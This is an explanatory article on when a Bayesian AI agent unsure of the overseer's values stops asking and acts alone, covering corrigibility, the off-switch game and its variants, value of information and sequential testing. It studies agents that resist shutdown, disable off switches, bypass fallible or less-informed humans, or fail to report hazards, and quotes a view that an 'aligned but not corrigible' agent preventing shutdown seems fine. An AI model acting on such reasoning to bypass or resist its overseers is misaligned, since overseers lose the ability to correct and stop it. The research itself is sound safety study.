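# Paying to ask: when does a Bayesian agent that is unsure of its values start acting on its own?

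## The agent, the overseer and the price of a question

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to everything it is unsure of, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. In most applications the agent is unsure about facts, such as where an obstacle is or whether a drug works. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have also studied agents that are unsure about the payoff itself. The designers of such an agent want it to serve some person or group, the overseer, but cannot write down what the overseer values. They instead give the agent a list of possibilities, with a probability for each, and leave it to learn more. It can learn by watching the overseer or by asking, but asking has a price because it takes up the overseer's time.

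The appeal of making an agent unsure of its values is that it then has a reason to consult the overseer before doing something the overseer might hate. An agent with one fixed goal has no reason to ask whether that goal is right. But the unsure agent's reason to ask weakens as it learns, because useful answers tend to make it surer, and at some point another answer may no longer be worth its price. From then on the agent acts on its own judgement, and the outcome depends heavily on what it has learned by that time and on whether the overseer can still stop it.

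### Where the question came from

The alignment literature came to this problem through the question of whether a machine would let people correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with whatever its makers see as an attempt to correct it. They set four requirements for such a system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist correction. If an agent maximises a utility function U (a rule that scores outcomes), its own continued effort is usually the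 best route to a high score on U, so a programmer who wants to replace U is an obstacle.

Early in the paper, Soares and colleagues rejected the seemingly easy fix of making the agent unsure of its utility function. In their deliberately crude example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, and trust that they can voice their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent does not know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, so it has every incentive to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it is unsure only about what satisfies people and does not consider that the programmers may have given it the wrong goal.

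The paper then reduces the problem to a single button. It takes an ordinary utility function, which the programmers wrote but do not fully trust, and a second function that rewards shutting down, and tries to combine them. The obvious method is to use the ordinary function until somebody presses the button and the shutdown function afterwards, but this fails. If shutting down yields too little utility, the agent will give up resources to prevent the button from being pressed. If it yields too much, the agent will give up resources to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing enough harm to alarm the programmers.

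A correction term can make the two cases equal in expectation, but the agent then plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the ordinary function gives 10 when a coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. The agent values watching the toss at 5. It values building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because the button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent also would not give up any utility, however little, to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues did not find a function that met all their requirements. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible, although *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an exact theorem for a one-step game, with the ordinary task as only one of five separate utilities.

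*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, sets a more ambitious target. The hard problem is to build an agent that reasons about itself as its programmers do, as unfinished and possibly containing errors. Such an agent would recognize that when it calculates that some drastic action is wonderful, the calculation may itself be a mistake, so it should check with the programmers first. Ordinary uncertainty about values is not enough because, in the article's words, an agent that has it "sums over all this uncertainty and plunges straight ahead on the maximizing action". If the designers add that the right values depend on facts about the programmers, a sufficiently advanced agent may prefer to take the programmers apart rather than ask them, because taking them apart would yield more information.

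*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post by michaelcohen, makes the first half of that complaint precise. An agent can be arbitrarily unsure of its utility function and still behave exactly like an agent whose known utility function is the probability-weighted average of the candidates. This happens whenever it expects no future observation to change its mind. Its behaviour is altered by the information it expects to gain, which michaelcohen measured as the expected divergence between its beliefs some rounds from now and its beliefs today. In a comment, Wei Dai pointed to earlier attempts to use such uncertainty, including Jessica Taylor's 2015 forum post "A first look at the hard problem of corrigibility", and remarked that they had not seemed very promising.

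The agent's behavior depends on what it assumes about the overseer. If it assumes that the overseer is perfectly rational, knows their own values and knows that the agent is listening, it will expect the overseer to transmit those values in full, which no real person can do. If it assumes that the overseer is unaware of it, it has to infer the values from the overseer's conduct, and it gains by arranging revealing situations, such as staged moral dilemmas. People would not call either agent corrigible, even though both are uncertain about the overseer's values and keen to learn them.

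*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a later agenda by Jessica Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, made asking a research problem of its own. They wanted methods that would let a system spot an ambiguity in what it had learned and query the user "only when necessary". They retold an old parable about an army classifier that learned to separate Soviet from American tanks by the weather in the photographs. A better system would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and asked. Their standard was severe, since they wanted the system to make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

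### Rounds, beliefs and the choice to ask

Time runs in rounds, numbered $t = 1, 2, \dots, n$. A reward function gives each available action a number that stands for how good it is by the overseer's lights. The agent has a set of candidate reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each possible value of the label $\theta$, and a prior $p(\theta)$, the probability it gives each candidate before it has any evidence. After it has seen a history $h$, it holds the posterior

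$$p(\theta \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(h \mid \theta')\,p(\theta')}.$$

The likelihood, $p(h \mid \theta)$, is the probability the agent assigns to a behaviour or answer $h$ if the overseer's values are $\theta$. For example, an assistant program that could decline clashing invitations for the overseer might give probability 0.7 to the overseer wanting this. If the overseer reads messages in a hurry and answers correctly nine times in ten, a "yes" raises the probability to 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, and a "no" lowers it to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. With a different likelihood, the same answer would change the probability by a different amount.

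In each round the agent can act, pass (do nothing), or ask at a cost $c$. Asking does not have to use up the round, so the agent can hear the answer and still act.

What the agent sees when it does not ask matters as much as the price of asking. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns from trial and error, the agent sees a reward after every action at no charge, so a bad choice eventually shows up as a bad score. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study an agent that receives a reward in every round but observes it only if it pays a fixed query cost. Such an agent can make the same mistake a thousand times without any evidence that something is wrong. This assumption suits the problem of human values rather well, because an agent cannot observe the overseer's opinion of an outcome just by observing the outcome. It is also a strong assumption,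 because real overseers complain without being asked. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* keeps the unseen reward but allows much more general questions and costs, with the fixed-price, instant answer of Krueger and colleagues as a special case.

### What an answer contains

The simplest answer is a number, the reward of an action. Krueger and colleagues use this kind of answer. In their model, the agent commits to an action and then decides whether to pay to learn its reward. It learns nothing directly about the actions it did not take, although its prior may link their rewards to the one it observes.

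An overseer can also name the action they prefer. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025), an agent has to label a stream of queries, and in each round it either guesses or pays an expert for the correct label. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lets the agent hand the choice to an advisor who knows the environment and the reward function, neither of which the agent knows. Such an answer protects the agent in the current round if the advisor is competent. But it doesn't show how much better the chosen action is than the alternatives, so the agent cannot tell a trivial preference from a narrowly avoided catastrophe.

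The third kind is permission. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, put an existing AI system behind a small interface. The system proposes an action, and the agent either plays it or asks. At the same moment, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human's process may keep the proposal, replace it, or shut the system down. In every other case the proposal goes ahead, even when the agent asks and the human trusts. A request for permission can therefore go through without anybody looking at it, and an agent that counted such a round as approval would be wrong.

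Their model has no hidden values, however. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes it as a game under full information and adds the private information that the Bayesian question needs. In the new game, the human privately knows the reward and the AI privately knows something about the quality of its own proposals, so each is uncertain about something the other knows.

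### Regret

To compare agents that ask at different times, researchers use regret: the total reward an agent loses, over all rounds, against a stated benchmark policy. Krueger and colleagues define it for a set of actions with unknown average rewards. Write $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ for the reward the agent gets in round $t$, and $Q_t$ for a marker that equals 1 if it asks in that round and 0 if it does not. Then

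$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + c\,Q_t\right)\right].$$

The benchmark is an agent that already knows the best action, takes it every time and never pays for a question. No learner can match it from the start, and even an agent that always acts well has a regret of $cn$ if it asks in every round. The goal is sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If regret grows as the square root of $n$, for example, a regret of 100 after ten thousand rounds becomes 1,000 after a million, and the average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

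Some papers count questions separately instead of adding them to the agent's total loss. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) treats a learner that can answer 0, answer 1 or abstain, and that may never observe its losses. In each round it decides whether to request the true label. The goal is sublinear regret with a number of queries that grows only logarithmically in the number of rounds. Separate counts are useful for safety because a single total cannot distinguish an agent that asks too much from one that does damage.

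An agent's regret depends on the benchmark, which can be either the best policy for the overseer's true reward function or what the overseer would have done in the agent's place. If the overseer makes mistakes, an agent can have zero regret by the second benchmark and high regret by the first.

### Acting alone, asking less, resisting correction

An agent acts alone in a round if it chooses an action without asking in that round. Any agent that does not ask in every round will sometimes act alone, and doing so in one round implies nothing about whether it will ask in the next.

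An agent is autonomous in the long run if the share of rounds in which it asks, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t Q_t$, tends to zero. Such an agent may keep asking forever. For example, one that asks in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on asks only twenty times in the first million rounds.

The markers $Q_t$ don't show whether an agent would resist correction when the overseer steps in uninvited to change it or shut it down. An agent that asked its last question years ago may still halt as soon as somebody tells it to, while the drugging agent of Soares and colleagues could poll people about opiates and stimulants indefinitely and still fight every attempt to turn it off. Good outcomes don't show whether an agent accepts correction either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a proposition that corrigibility and net benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent can have either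 without the other. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, Rohin Shah gave the example of an agent that has a sound prior and reads its evidence correctly. He called such an agent "aligned but not corrigible" and wrote that maximising expected utility seemed fine to him in that case, even though the agent would prevent people from shutting it down.

The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse not asking with escaping correction. Overman and Bayati deliberately rule out any human override when their agent plays, so they use "corrigibility" for its willingness to submit to oversight at all. Their model extends the off-switch game, a one-shot model of whether a robot will let a human switch it off. Within such a model, not asking and escaping correction are the same act, but only because the modeller has given the human no other way to intervene. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026)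 adopts a requirement closer to the everyday meaning of corrigibility, which is that in specified circumstances the agent does not try to prevent requests that it shut down. An agent can meet that requirement without ever asking a question.

### A running example

Most of the difficulties appear even in a very small case. In each round the agent can take one action, such as declining a clashing invitation, or pass. Taking the action has a payoff of +1 if the overseer wants it and −2 if not. The agent's prior probability that the overseer wants it is 0.7. Asking reduces the payoff by 0.05, the overseer answers truthfully, and the agent can still act in the same round.

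| | Overseer wants the action (0.7) | Overseer does not (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +1 | −2 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | −0.05, then act or pass | −0.05, then act or pass |

The agent sees no reward unless it asks, so it can act for a hundred rounds, lose 200 points, and still hold exactly the beliefs it started with. Here, unlike in the model of Krueger and colleagues, the answer comes before the action, so asking can prevent a mistake as well as inform later decisions. In this case, a reward of −2, a stated preference for passing and a refusal of permission all give the agent the same information. The kind of answer does matter when there are several actions to choose from.

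A regret of 10 could come from 200 questions followed by no unwanted actions, or from five unwanted actions and no questions. An overseer might well feel differently about these two cases.

The example deliberately leaves open whether the overseer's wish is the same in every round. If it is, the agent needs only one truthful answer, but if the wish varies with the circumstances, an earlier "yes" is weak evidence about the current round. Either way, the agent must first decide whether to spend 0.05 on a question.

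## When a single question is worth its price

An agent that gives probability 0.7 to the overseer wanting the action expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 from acting and nothing from passing. If it asks first, it will act on a "yes" and pass on a "no", so it expects 0.7 before the price of the question and 0.65 after it. The answer raises the expected reward from 0.1 to 0.7. This rise of 0.6 is the value of information, and the agent should ask whenever it exceeds the price $c$. For a truthful answer that reveals the overseer's reward function,

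$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a R_\theta(a)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[R_\theta(a)\right].$$

The first term is what the agent expects if it can choose after learning $\theta$, and the second is what it expects if it has to choose now.

If the overseer wants the action with probability $p$, acting is worth $3p - 2$, passing is worth 0, and asking is worth $p - 0.05$. Asking beats passing when $p$ is above 0.05 and beats acting when $p$ is below 0.975, so the agent asks when $p$ is between those values.

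| Probability that the overseer wants the action | Best choice without asking | Value of information | What the agent does at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | pass, worth 0 | 0.03 | passes |
| 0.30 | pass, worth 0 | 0.30 | asks |
| 0.70 | act, worth 0.10 | 0.60 | asks |
| 0.95 | act, worth 0.85 | 0.10 | asks |
| 0.98 | act, worth 0.94 | 0.04 | acts |

The agent tolerates a 5% chance of wrongly passing but only a 2.5% chance of wrongly acting, because wrongly acting is twice as bad. The question is worth most at $p = 2/3$, where the agent is indifferent between acting and passing, rather than at $p = 1/2$, where it is most unsure of the overseer's wish. The value of information measures how much the agent stands to lose by choosing wrongly, not just how unsure it is.

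If the wish stays the same for 1,000 rounds, one answer settles them all and is worth a thousand times as much, but its price is still 0.05. The agent then acts alone only when $1 - p$ is below 0.000025, or one chance in forty thousand. At $p = 0.99$, an agent with one round ahead acts without asking, but with 1,000 rounds ahead it would pay up to 20 for the answer.

An unreliable answer is worth less. If the overseer is right only nine times in ten, the answer at $p = 0.7$ is worth 0.47 instead of 0.6, and in a single round the agent asks only for $p$ between about 0.23 and 0.92. Above about 0.947 the answer is worth exactly nothing, because the agent would still act after hearing "no". (Several such answers together could change its mind, which matters once there are many rounds.)

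### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Suppose a question has possible answers $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and the agent can either choose an action now or hear the answer first. Good's result is the inequality

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid e_k] \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,\mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid e_k].$$

On the left, the agent picks the best action for each answer, while on the right it has to use one action for all of them. The agent could still use that action after hearing the answer, so it cannot expect to do worse by listening. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the answer is.

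Under Good's assumptions, an agent therefore has no strict reason to stop asking when questions are free. At worst it is indifferent, so any strict preference for acting alone must come from the cost of asking. Ramsey had shown before Good that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in a note that long went unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

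Besides a price of zero, Good's theorem requires that asking not change what the actions lead to. Asking can change this, as when an assistant spoils a surprise party by asking its overseer whether they would like one. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and examines the presuppositions of the proof. The agent must also have a single probability for each possibility. Bradley and Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as one that believes only that $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Unclear evidence is less of a problem, because Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's argument to an agent that is never quite certain what it has observed.

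### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to an agent that can prevent people from switching it off. The robot moves first. It can take an action at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch, or it can announce the action and wait, or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's sole aim is to maximize the value to the human.

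A rational human lets the action through exactly when it is worth having, so waiting yields $\max(U, 0)$. The robot's incentive to defer is therefore

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

This incentive is the value of information again, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with the theorem about free information. It is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, even if it is nearly sure that the action is good. In the running example, a small off-switch game where $U$ is either +1 or −2, the formula gives the same 0.6 as before at $p = 0.7$.

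The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence about $U$. If the robot thinks the switch goes off at random, waiting is never better than immediately choosing the better of acting and shutting down. The human must also be the robot's only source of evidence about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another way to learn about $U$ might disable the switch, gather that evidence, and only then decide what to do.

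### Adding a price

Waiting costs nothing in the original game. With a price, the robot asks only if $\Delta > c$, and the comparison is easy to work out when its belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu \ge 0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\Delta = \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma) - \mu\,\Phi(-\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a point. Take two robots that both expect the action to be worth 0.5. For the one with a standard deviation of 1, the incentive is 0.352 − 0.154, or about 0.198. For the one with a standard deviation of 0.2, it is about 0.0004. At a price of 0.05 the unsure robot asks and the confident robot acts alone, although both would ask if it were free. The changeover comes at a standard deviation of about 0.53.

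The confident robot gives a probability of about 0.6% to the action being harmful. It doesn't ask because its belief is normal with a small spread, so the expected loss when the action is harmful is only about 0.06. If the action instead gained 1 with probability 0.994 and lost 100 otherwise, the chance of harm would be nearly the same, but the question would be worth 0.6, twelve times its price. Whether the agent asks can therefore depend on the probability its prior assigns to rare disasters, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may well get that probability wrong.

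Designers could make the robot defer more by making it less sure than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that, past a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthens the incentive to wait but lowers the value the robot produces. That value falls more sharply when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The original paper is often cited as proof that uncertainty makes an agent accept oversight, so it matters how much of the result still holds when asking has a price. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, concluded that when it does, the best agent will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework of games in which a robot serves a human whose reward function only the human knows.) They did not think this was obviously bad.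 A household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate is safe but practically useless. The agent in their example also shuts off if somebody explicitly tells it to.

Freedman and Gleave found a separate problem in longer games. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth +1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it does not shut off, because it has 99 rounds left to propose something better. They suggest letting the human also reply "wait". A human who wants another proposal can then say so, and the robot can take an order to shut off literally. This works in theory, provided that the human never gives the wrong reply.

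### When the overseer makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

They model a fallible human as someone who approves an action worth $U$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$. Such a person rarely errs when the stakes are high and often errs when they are low, and a larger $\beta$ means more errors. Write $\pi(U)$ for this probability. With a normal belief, the incentive to defer becomes

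$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C),$$

where $\pi'$ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term rewards the robot for deferring to somebody whose decisions track the value of the action. The second is what it would lose if the overruling were random.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, reduced this to an exact threshold. The robot is willing to defer, at no charge, if and only if

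$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With a mean of 0.5, the robot with standard deviation 1 defers to anyone whose $\beta$ is at most 1, including a person who misjudges an action worth half a point 38% of the time. The robot with standard deviation 0.2 requires a $\beta$ of at most 0.04. It would bypass a person with a slightly higher $\beta$, even though that person almost never misjudges an action worth half a point and misjudges one worth a tenth of a point only about 8% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues also found that two robots that would each defer when alone may stop deferring when the payoff of their joint action is not the sum of the separate payoffs.

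Free oversight can have negative value, although free information cannot, because a robot that waits must accept the human's decision, whereas Good's agent may ignore what it hears. If the overseer is right nine times in ten and $p$ is 0.96, acting is worth 0.88 and leaving the decision to the overseer is worth 0.856, a loss of 0.024. The robot would avoid this loss if it could overrule the overseer, but then the overseer would have no control over it.

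These formulas assume that the human's errors follow one particular curve and that the robot's belief is normally distributed. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops both assumptions. It shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. The calculation implies that deferring beats acting when the harm the human would stop exceeds the good the human would wrongly block.

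In the running example, at $p = 0.7$, an overseer who stops every unwanted action prevents an expected loss of 0.6. If the same overseer also refuses nine out of ten wanted actions, the agent forgoes an expected gain of 0.63 and does slightly better acting alone. Asking an overseer who approves everything has no value, because they never prevent a loss. An overall accuracy rate doesn't show whether an overseer tends to refuse wanted actions or approve unwanted ones.

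Wängberg and colleagues model a human error as the choice of a person who wants the opposite of what the human wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that people who minimise their own utility are unrealistic, and that the robot in this model never learns anybody's preferences. The first objection has little force against the five-number rule, which needs only the error rates. The second is more serious, because the rule takes the robot's beliefs as given. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the possibility that those beliefs are wrong.

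### When the agent knows something the overseer does not

In all these versions, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) removed that assumption and found that the robot's best choice may be to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which.

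| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human learns nothing from being asked. The code is then worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses it, and +2 on version 2.0, so the human approves it. The pair earns 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and waits only when it has the new code, which could crash an old machine. This earns 7/4, more than any other pair of policies, because the human can infer from the request that the assistant has the new code.

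Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the human's observations already contain whatever the assistant's reveal about the situation, and that never deferring is optimal in the reverse case. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human can see the full number, the assistant runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

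Letting the assistant say everything it has seen does solve the problem. It can then always defer at no loss, and in the file example the pair would earn 2, more than under either of the other policies. A request that reads "may I run this?" is much less useful than one that also says which version the code is for. But letting the assistant share only part of what it has seen doesn't always lead it to defer more. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which adding one possible message turns an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does.

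Their model has no cost for asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* includes one and shows how it can keep an agent from reporting an urgent problem. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grab from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the grab will topple the stack, for an expected loss of 840. On a sound shelf the grab would be worth 430. The operator cannot see the bracket and gives the hazard a probability of 0.30, so the grab looks worth 49 to her on average and she would let it proceed. In the model, she decides whether she is willing to intervene before she learns whether the robot has asked. The robot foresees that asking would cost 100 and change nothing, so it makes the grab without asking and the stack falls.

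If the robot and the operator both understood a question to mean "I have seen a hazard", the operator would stop the robot whenever it asked. That understanding would be worth 96 on average after subtracting the price of asking, even though the robot assigns only a 50% probability to the operator having these values. In the failing case, the robot applies the one-round rule correctly, but its question has no value because nobody has arranged for the operator to respond to it.

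The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference above its ordinary task, so it does not weigh the value of a question against the task. In the file example, an assistant that always waited and could not explain itself would score 1 instead of 7/4, so putting deference first would lose 3/4 of a point per game.

### Beliefs learned from examples

The formulas so far assume that the robot is given a probability distribution. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot learns it from a set of comparisons between options that the human sends first. The robot uses these to compute a posterior over the human's utility function, then decides whether to implement a new option, leave things as they are, or defer.

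Without a price on messages, their results match the original game: an uncertain robot should always defer to a rational human, and a robot that is certain should never defer to a fallible one. With a price, a robot that is certain never defers even to a rational human, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected gain covers the price. They advise people who value their supervisory role not to penalise messages to the robot. That seems too strong as general advice, since supervision takes up the overseer's time whether or not anybody tells the robot. They also warn that a person forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days. The robot will treat this as error and have less reason to defer.

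Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. They compared three approximate ways of computing a full posterior with a method that keeps only the most probable utility function, much as an ordinary neural network would. The three posterior methods led to broadly similar decisions. The robot that kept only its best guess never deferred, because without uncertainty it assigns every question a value of zero, even when its guess is poor.

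## How Bayesian learning brings the questions to an end

An agent that keeps a full posterior still stops asking eventually, because further answers usually become worth less while the agent gives up just as much to get them. Suppose the overseer's wish in the running example never changes and the agent can ask one question a round. Each answer is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the answers are again the agent's only evidence.

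### An agent that values only the current round

At the prior of 0.7, acting without asking is worth 0.1. If the agent asks, it expects a "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 and a "no" with probability 0.38. Its posterior is then

$$P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 0.903, \qquad P(\text{wanted} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.368.$$

After a "yes" the agent acts, with an expected payoff of 3 × 0.903 − 2, or about 0.71. After a "no" it passes. Before it hears the answer, it therefore expects 0.62 × 0.71 = 0.44, which is 0.34 more than it expects without asking. Asking reduces its payoff by only 0.05, so it asks.

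In the next round, the agent repeats the calculation from its new belief. If the first answer was "yes", a "no" now would cancel it and return the belief to 0.7, where acting is still the better choice. Neither answer can change what the agent does, so the question is worth nothing. If the first answer was "no", a "yes" now would also return the belief to 0.7, and the agent would act for an expected gain of 0.1. The agent gives that "yes" a probability of 0.42, so the question is worth 0.042, slightly less than its price. The agent therefore doesn't ask in either case. Because it learns nothing more, the calculation is the same in every later round, and the agent acts forever if the first answer was "yes" and passes forever if it was "no".

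The agent settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.2: 0.06 for taking an unwanted action after a false "yes" and 0.14 for missing a wanted one after a false "no". An unwanted action loses 2 points and a missed one loses 1, so the expected loss is 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26 points a round, or 260 points over 1,000 rounds. In exchange, the agent avoids a few questions, each with a penalty of 0.05 points.

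The agent stops asking partly because it judges each question on its own. After a "no", a second question seems not quite worth asking, but a "yes" to it would bring the agent back to 0.7, where a third question is worth 0.34. An agent that planned even two questions ahead would keep asking.

### An agent that plans for a thousand rounds

With 1,000 rounds ahead, small doubts become expensive. Since a "no" exactly cancels a "yes", only the lead of one over the other matters.

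| Lead of "yes" over "no" | Probability that the overseer wants the action | Expected loss per round if the agent acts | Over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 600 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.19 | 194 |
| 2 | 0.974 | 0.052 | 52 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.0033 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.21 |
| 7 | 0.99997 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |

Increasing the lead by one removes about three quarters of the remaining loss. If the overseer does want the action, this takes 1/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 1.7 questions on average, at a cost of 0.083. Going from six to seven saves about 0.16, which is more than the cost, but going from seven to eight would save only about 0.04, so the agent stops at seven.

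This is a small case of sequential testing, the statistics of deciding between hypotheses when each observation costs something. Its basic tool is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. As TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* describes it, the test adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the observations one at a time and stops as soon as the total leaves a fixed interval. In the running example a "yes" adds ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or 1.386, and a "no" subtracts the same amount. If the overseer wants the action, the average step is

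$$D = 0.8 \ln 4 - 0.2 \ln 4 \approx 0.832.$$

Suppose the agent is willing to stop once its probability of error is about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds. The expected damage over all the rounds is then about one mistaken round. Odds of $n$ to 1 correspond to a total of about $\ln n$. Wald's identity states that the expected total equals the expected number of observations times the average step, so

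$$\mathbb{E}[\text{questions}] \approx \frac{\ln n}{D} = \frac{\ln 1000}{0.832} \approx 8.3.$$

This formula gives about eight questions, but it keeps only the leading term and leaves out the prior, the stakes and the price. The price makes a noticeable difference here. A question costs only a twentieth of a point, so the agent does better to keep asking until the expected damage is well below that of one mistaken round. Replacing $n$ with $n/c$, or 20,000, gives 11.9 questions. Computing the best stopping points directly gives a lead of seven for "yes" and eight for "no", and an average of about 12 questions. An agent that stops there is wrong with a probability of about 0.00003, and its expected loss over 1,000 rounds, including the price of its questions, is about 2 points instead of 260.

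The number of questions grows very slowly with the number of rounds. Multiplying the number of rounds by ten adds fewer than three questions, so an agent with a million rounds ahead asks about 20 times, or in 0.002% of its rounds, compared with 1.2% for the agent with 1,000 rounds.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that, among tests with the same error probabilities, this test needs the fewest observations (here, questions) on average under both hypotheses, a result that *Optimal Sequential Procedures with Bayes Decision Rules* restates. Brown (2011), in *ECE531 Lecture 12*, lists three conditions under which deciding with no observations may be sensible: a very high price per observation, a prior close to 0 or 1, and very noisy observations.

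The formula assumes that the overseer's errors are independent. An overseer who misunderstood the question the first time may well misunderstand it again, in which case twelve answers give little more information than one.

### Settling on the wrong choice forever

An agent that goes on forever usually discounts the future, so that a reward $t$ rounds from now counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, for some $\gamma$ below 1. All future rounds together then count as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$ undiscounted rounds, which is 1,000 if $\gamma$ is 0.999. This agent stops asking at the same leads as the agent with 1,000 rounds, but about 29 in a million such agents would then make the wrong choice in every round forever.

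Economists call this incomplete learning and first studied it in sellers. A seller does not know how demand depends on price and learns only from whether customers buy. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, trace this research to Rothschild, who found in 1974 that a seller who follows the optimal discounted policy with a finite set of prices is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually. McLennan showed in 1984 that learning can also remain incomplete when the seller can choose any price in a range, and later work by Easley and Kiefer and by Aghion and others extended the finding to fairly general sets of actions.

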